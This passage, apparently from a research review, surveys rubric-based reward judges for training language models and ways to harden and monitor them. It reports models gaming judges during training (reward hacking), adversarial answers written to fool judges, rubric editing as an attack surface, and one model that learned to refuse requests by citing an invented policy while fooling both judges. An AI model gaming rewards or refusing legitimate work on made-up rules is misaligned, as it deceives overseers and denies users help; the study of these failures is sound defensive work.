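|---|---|
| Parts are easier to judge than wholes | Splitting helped weaker judges and caught omissions, but larger models often graded at least as well with one score |
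| Errors on different parts don't line up | A halo effect links the scores, and one vague answer can fool a judge on many criteria |
| The criteria cover what matters | Medical rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and very little to faults |
| The combining rule reflects importance | Under a weighted sum, minor points made up for missing critical advice |
| All of this stays true during optimization | Models learned to write the kinds of answers that judges wrongly credit |

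Newer data on whether parts are easier to judge agree with the older results. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) gave three judges seven rubrics for choosing between two answers. The judges either named a winner directly or scored each criterion first. On average across the rubrics, scoring the criteria first raised agreement with human preferences by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 0.2 for DeepSeek-V3, but lowered it by 0.6 for Kimi K2.5, the largest of the three.

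The assumption about optimization fails most often. In most of the long training runs that an outside judge checked, the outside score stalled or fell while the training score kept rising. Optimization usually causes this by exposing a weakness in one of the other assumptions, such as a criterion the judge misreads or a fault the rubric doesn't mention. Missing criteria are probably the hardest to fix, because even a perfectly accurate judge can't deduct points for something the rubric leaves out.

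Overall verdicts have many of the same problems as rubrics, and models have gamed them too. Several teams have therefore tried to repair rubrics instead of abandoning them.

### Making single criteria harder to fool

RLR³, a training method for questions about images that Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, gives the judge less to decide. The previous section described its gate on essential criteria. When a criterion has a definite correct value, such as a number, a time or the position of an object, a language model only copies the relevant value from the answer being judged, and a program compares it with the correct one. About 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data worked this way. The language model still judges the rest.

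RLR³ also limits what the language model can see. The model doesn't see the correct value while it copies a value from the answer, and it never sees the image. If a question asks what time a clock shows and the answer describes the hands without giving a time, a judge that can see the clock might work out the time itself and award the point.

To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues built 1,000 bad answers of four kinds and measured how often the judge wrongly gave them credit. The table leaves out irrelevant answers, which rarely received credit from any version of the judge.

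| Version | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Wrong credit: no final answer | Wrong credit: plausible but wrong | Wrong credit: written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers was almost the same in every version, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the benefit. The benefit is modest, and answers written to fool the judge still earned undeserved credit 18% of the time. With the full method, these answers succeeded more often on the criteria that a program checks (21.4%) than on those the model judges (13.7%). The program can only check the value that a language model finds for it.

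Training with RLR³ raised average scores on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training with a reward based on the final answer alone. Yu and colleagues did not compare RLR³ with a reward based on an overall verdict, so the result doesn't show which of those two rewards is harder to game.

No program can check whether an answer explains a risk clearly, but developers can at least attack a rubric that includes such criteria before they use it. Roy and colleagues had one model write answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model scored the answers out of 10, and a third, which did not see the scores, decided whether each answer violated the criterion. An attack succeeded if the answer scored at least 7 and the third model found a violation.

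With 500 attacks per criterion, 46.4% succeeded against the original rubrics. Roy and colleagues then had a model rewrite the weak criteria, for example by capping the score of answers with a certain flaw. They kept a revision only if it reduced successful attacks without making judges agree less on a development set. The success rate fell to 36.0%, while agreement between judges fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519 (where 1 is perfect). Without the condition on agreement, the success rate fell further, to 29.9%, and agreement dropped to 0.488.

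Agreement between judges was a poor predictor of how easily a rubric could be exploited. Among rubrics from five other methods, the one with the second-highest agreement (0.558) was the easiest to exploit, at 51.7%, and the one with the lowest agreement (0.319) was the hardest, at 29.7%. Roy and colleagues suggest that specific criteria give an attacker a precise target. This casts some doubt on the usual advice to make criteria as specific as possible. However, the criteria in the hardest rubric to exploit applied to only 3% of prompts, which may also have made high scores rare.

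These success rates are rough. People who checked the violations reported by the third model agreed with 72.7% of them, so more than a quarter of the successful attacks may have been acceptable answers. Roy and colleagues also did not train a model on the repaired rubrics, and just one of the attacks that still work could do a lot of damage if a model learned to use it during training.

### Finding the missing criteria

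In *Many Voices, One Reward* (July 2026), Fu, Yang and colleagues tried to fill gaps in rubrics by asking a language model for criteria from five roles: a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. One question asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric from a single general prompt rewarded listing all the companies, while the five-role rubric rewarded admitting that this was impractical and narrowing the scope.

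Five judges of different sizes picked the better answer more often with these rubrics than with any of three alternatives, by 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points across three benchmarks. The larger number of criteria doesn't fully explain the improvement. On two of the benchmarks, the smallest judge's accuracy was 51.2% and 55.1% with rubrics from the five roles, compared with 43.9% and 45.1% with rubrics from five repetitions of the general prompt.

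Fu and colleagues also tested whether poor answers could pass the rubrics. For each of 400 questions, they showed GPT-4o a rubric and asked it to write an answer that met every criterion but was bad in every way the rubric did not cover. GPT-4o then scored each answer's overall quality from 0 to 10. If a rubric covers nearly everything that matters, such an answer should be hard to write, and even GPT-4o's attempts should be fairly good. They report that answers could satisfy the single-prompt rubrics and still be poor.

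This is a sensible test of coverage, but the same model wrote the answers and scored them. The procedure as described also doesn't check that the answers met the rubric, so a bad answer that failed half the criteria would count as evidence of a gap in the rubric.

The training results are more specific about what the extra roles added. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each kind of rubric and tested it on HealthBench-Hard:

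| HealthBench axis | Untrained | Best single-prompt rubric | Five roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication quality | 40.6 | 43.0 | 55.1 |
| Instruction following | 34.0 | 35.5 | 42.0 |
| Context awareness | 16.9 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy | 21.5 | 25.8 | 24.3 |
| Completeness | 14.9 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| **Average** | **25.6** | **28.7** | **32.1** |

Communication quality accounts for 2.4 of the 3.4 points by which the five roles beat the single prompt. Accuracy and completeness were slightly lower with the five roles than with the single prompt. The model seems to have learned to present its answers better without making them more correct.

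A rubric's author may also not realize what is missing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues removed one section at a time from published research papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements. The same two models then served as judges. When asked which version was better, without a rubric, they preferred the model-written text in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With standard rubrics that a model had generated for each paper, the model-written text scored higher every time.

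The rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results that the section should convey. A section scored well if it summarized the whole paper, and the human original lost points for details its author had deliberately left out. The rubric and the overall verdict mostly agreed, and both were usually wrong if the expert prose was better, as the researchers believed.

Li and colleagues then used the human sections to develop new rubrics. Over seven rounds, a model was shown where the rubrics had favoured machine-written text and revised the instructions for writing rubrics so that the human text would score higher. On five papers not used in this process, the average score for human writing rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the score for model writing fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new criteria rewarded concision and careful selection more than coverage.

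These numbers do not prove that the new rubrics measure quality, because the process was designed to widen that gap. A rubric that detected one model's habits would also widen it, although the instructions prohibited relying on superficial signs. Li and colleagues also assumed that the published sections were better, without having readers compare them blind with the model's versions.

The training results are better evidence. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on learned rubrics, then did a blind comparison of sections that the trained and untrained models wrote for the researchers' own papers. They preferred the trained model's version 16 times out of 18. The test was small and the judges had a stake in the result, but they knew the papers well.

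They also learned three successive sets of rubrics, each targeting weaknesses that remained in the current model, and trained on only the first two. On a scale where human writing scores 10, training raised the model's score on the first set from 8.1 to 11.3, and on the unused third set from 8.4 to 9.6. The model had improved, but by less than its score on the training rubrics suggested.

Good rubrics did not make up for a weak judge either. When Qwen3.5-27B applied learned rubrics to stories and Wikipedia sections, it ranked model writing above human writing, while stronger judges ranked the human writing higher.

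### Changing the rubric during training

A shortcut pays off at every training step if the rubric never changes. Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, removes a random share of the criteria at each step before computing the reward:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

This is the usual weighted score, except for $m_k$, which is 1 if criterion $k$ is kept and 0 if it is dropped. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric, because GRPO compares them with one another.

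Suppose one answer leads another by five points. If the entire lead comes from one criterion, dropping each criterion with a probability of 50% removes it half the time. If the lead comes from five criteria worth one point each, it disappears completely only 3% of the time. The average lead is 2.5 points in both cases, so a shortcut still helps an answer on average, but less reliably. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

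The results below are for Qwen3-8B, and the scores come from the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600. "Wrong credits" are criteria that the training judge accepted and Claude rejected.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score | Late score | Late wrong credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
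| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score Claude gave fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The training judge's scores barely differed between the two runs. At step 600 it accepted 89.5% of the science criteria without dropout and 88.3% with it, while Claude accepted 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with it.

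Nearly every result comes from a single run, and the one repeated experiment gives reason for caution. Yang and colleagues twice trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medicine with 50% dropout, and its late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. The model trained without dropout scored 23.2%, so the model scored higher with dropout in only one of the two runs. The 8-billion-parameter model's seven-point gain in science is much larger than the 3.1-point gap between those runs, so it's less likely to be due to chance.

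Rubrics often contain repeated criteria, which weakens the method. In one medical rubric, several criteria require the age at which a common elbow injury peaks. If three criteria require the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are absent in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together. This raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of two repeated runs. The gain is about 0.9 when both runs are averaged for each method.

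Dropping too many criteria also does harm. At a 60% dropout rate, the late medical score was 27.7%, slightly below the result without dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover the answer's quality.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) goes further and generates new criteria throughout training. It trains two versions of the same language model together, one to write answers and one to write rubrics. At each step, a judge scores every answer on several new rubrics, and the average is the answer's reward. The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts. The reward is higher if the rubrics spread the answers' scores apart, if their criteria differ from one another, if they resemble the rubrics that came with the training data, and if using them to revise an answer raises its score on those original rubrics.

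The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. RaR-Medicine is another medical test, and FollowBench measures how often a model meets every constraint in an instruction. All the rubric training started from a model already trained to imitate another model's answers.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 47.8% |
| Imitation only | 23.8% | 45.7% | 38.8% |
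| Fixed rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Changing rubrics, tied to the originals | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| Changing rubrics, not tied to anything | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

Changing the rubrics worked well as long as the original rubrics served as an anchor. Without them, the model still improved on HealthBench but ended below the untrained model on the other two tests. Much of that loss came from the imitation stage, but the unanchored rubrics added to it. This is because the reward for spreading scores apart can favour a criterion such as "uses a heading" as much as "gives the correct dose" if both separate the answers equally well, and only the anchor favours the criterion about the dose.

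It's also unclear how much the adaptation itself contributes. Ding and colleagues found that even an untrained rubric writer led to better results than the fixed rubrics. It still produced new rubrics at each step, so some of the benefit may come from variety alone, as in Rubric Dropout. They ran each experiment once, and because they used the same judge for training and testing, the scores could include gains from gaming that judge. They also warn that training the two models together may amplify biases that both share.

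### Using disagreement as an alarm

All of these repairs leave some exploitable errors, so developers still need a check from outside the training process. They can, for example, train on the rubric score, keep another signal out of training, and monitor whether the two diverge. A stronger judge with the same rubric can reveal where the training judge gave credit wrongly, but catching faults that no criterion mentions requires a judge without the rubric.

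The two-judge tracking by Yang and colleagues is the closest test of this idea. Claude cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, but occasional checks were enough to catch the decline. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest Claude score would have gained 3.0 points in medicine and 17.1 in science over the late average without dropout, compared with 2.0 and 7.0 for Rubric Dropout. The real advantage of keeping that checkpoint would be somewhat smaller, because the highest of about 30 noisy scores is partly luck, but this approach needs no change to the training method.

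To find out why the outside score fell, reviewers could start with answers where the two signals conflict. They would check whether the answer meets the criteria it got credit for, whether it has a fault the rubric doesn't cover, and whether minor points outweighed something essential. Each of these problems needs a different fix. If the answer turns out to be good, the conflict was a false alarm.

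There could be too many conflicts to review them all. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the panel's verdicts with and without the rubric conflicted on roughly seven out of ten prompts. A random sample would be enough to diagnose a training run like that. Reviewing every conflict makes more sense when a system is choosing individual answers and a mistake could be serious.

But reviewing only conflicts misses bad answers that both signals accept. Suppose the signals conflict on 150 of 1,000 answers, and 85 of the other 850 are bad answers that both accept. Reviewers who see only the conflicts will never find these 85. If they also check 100 random answers from the 850, they should find about ten. In the writing study by Li and colleagues, the rubric and the overall verdict both preferred the model's prose in most cases, so reviewing only conflicts would have skipped those cases.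 The model that learned to refuse requests by citing an invented policy also fooled both its training judge and the stronger reference.

Human judgments and facts that a program can check protect better against shared errors than another AI judge does.

Training on the held-out signal makes it unreliable as a warning, and using it to choose between models can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good training recipes, and the held-out score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The recipe with the highest score will appear about 1.9 points better than it is. Developers who use the held-out signal to choose a model therefore need a separate signal for the final test, such as the third set of rubrics that Li and colleagues had.

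Changes to the rubric need the same care. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that someone can edit a rubric to shift a judge's verdicts while the rubric still passes its validation tests.
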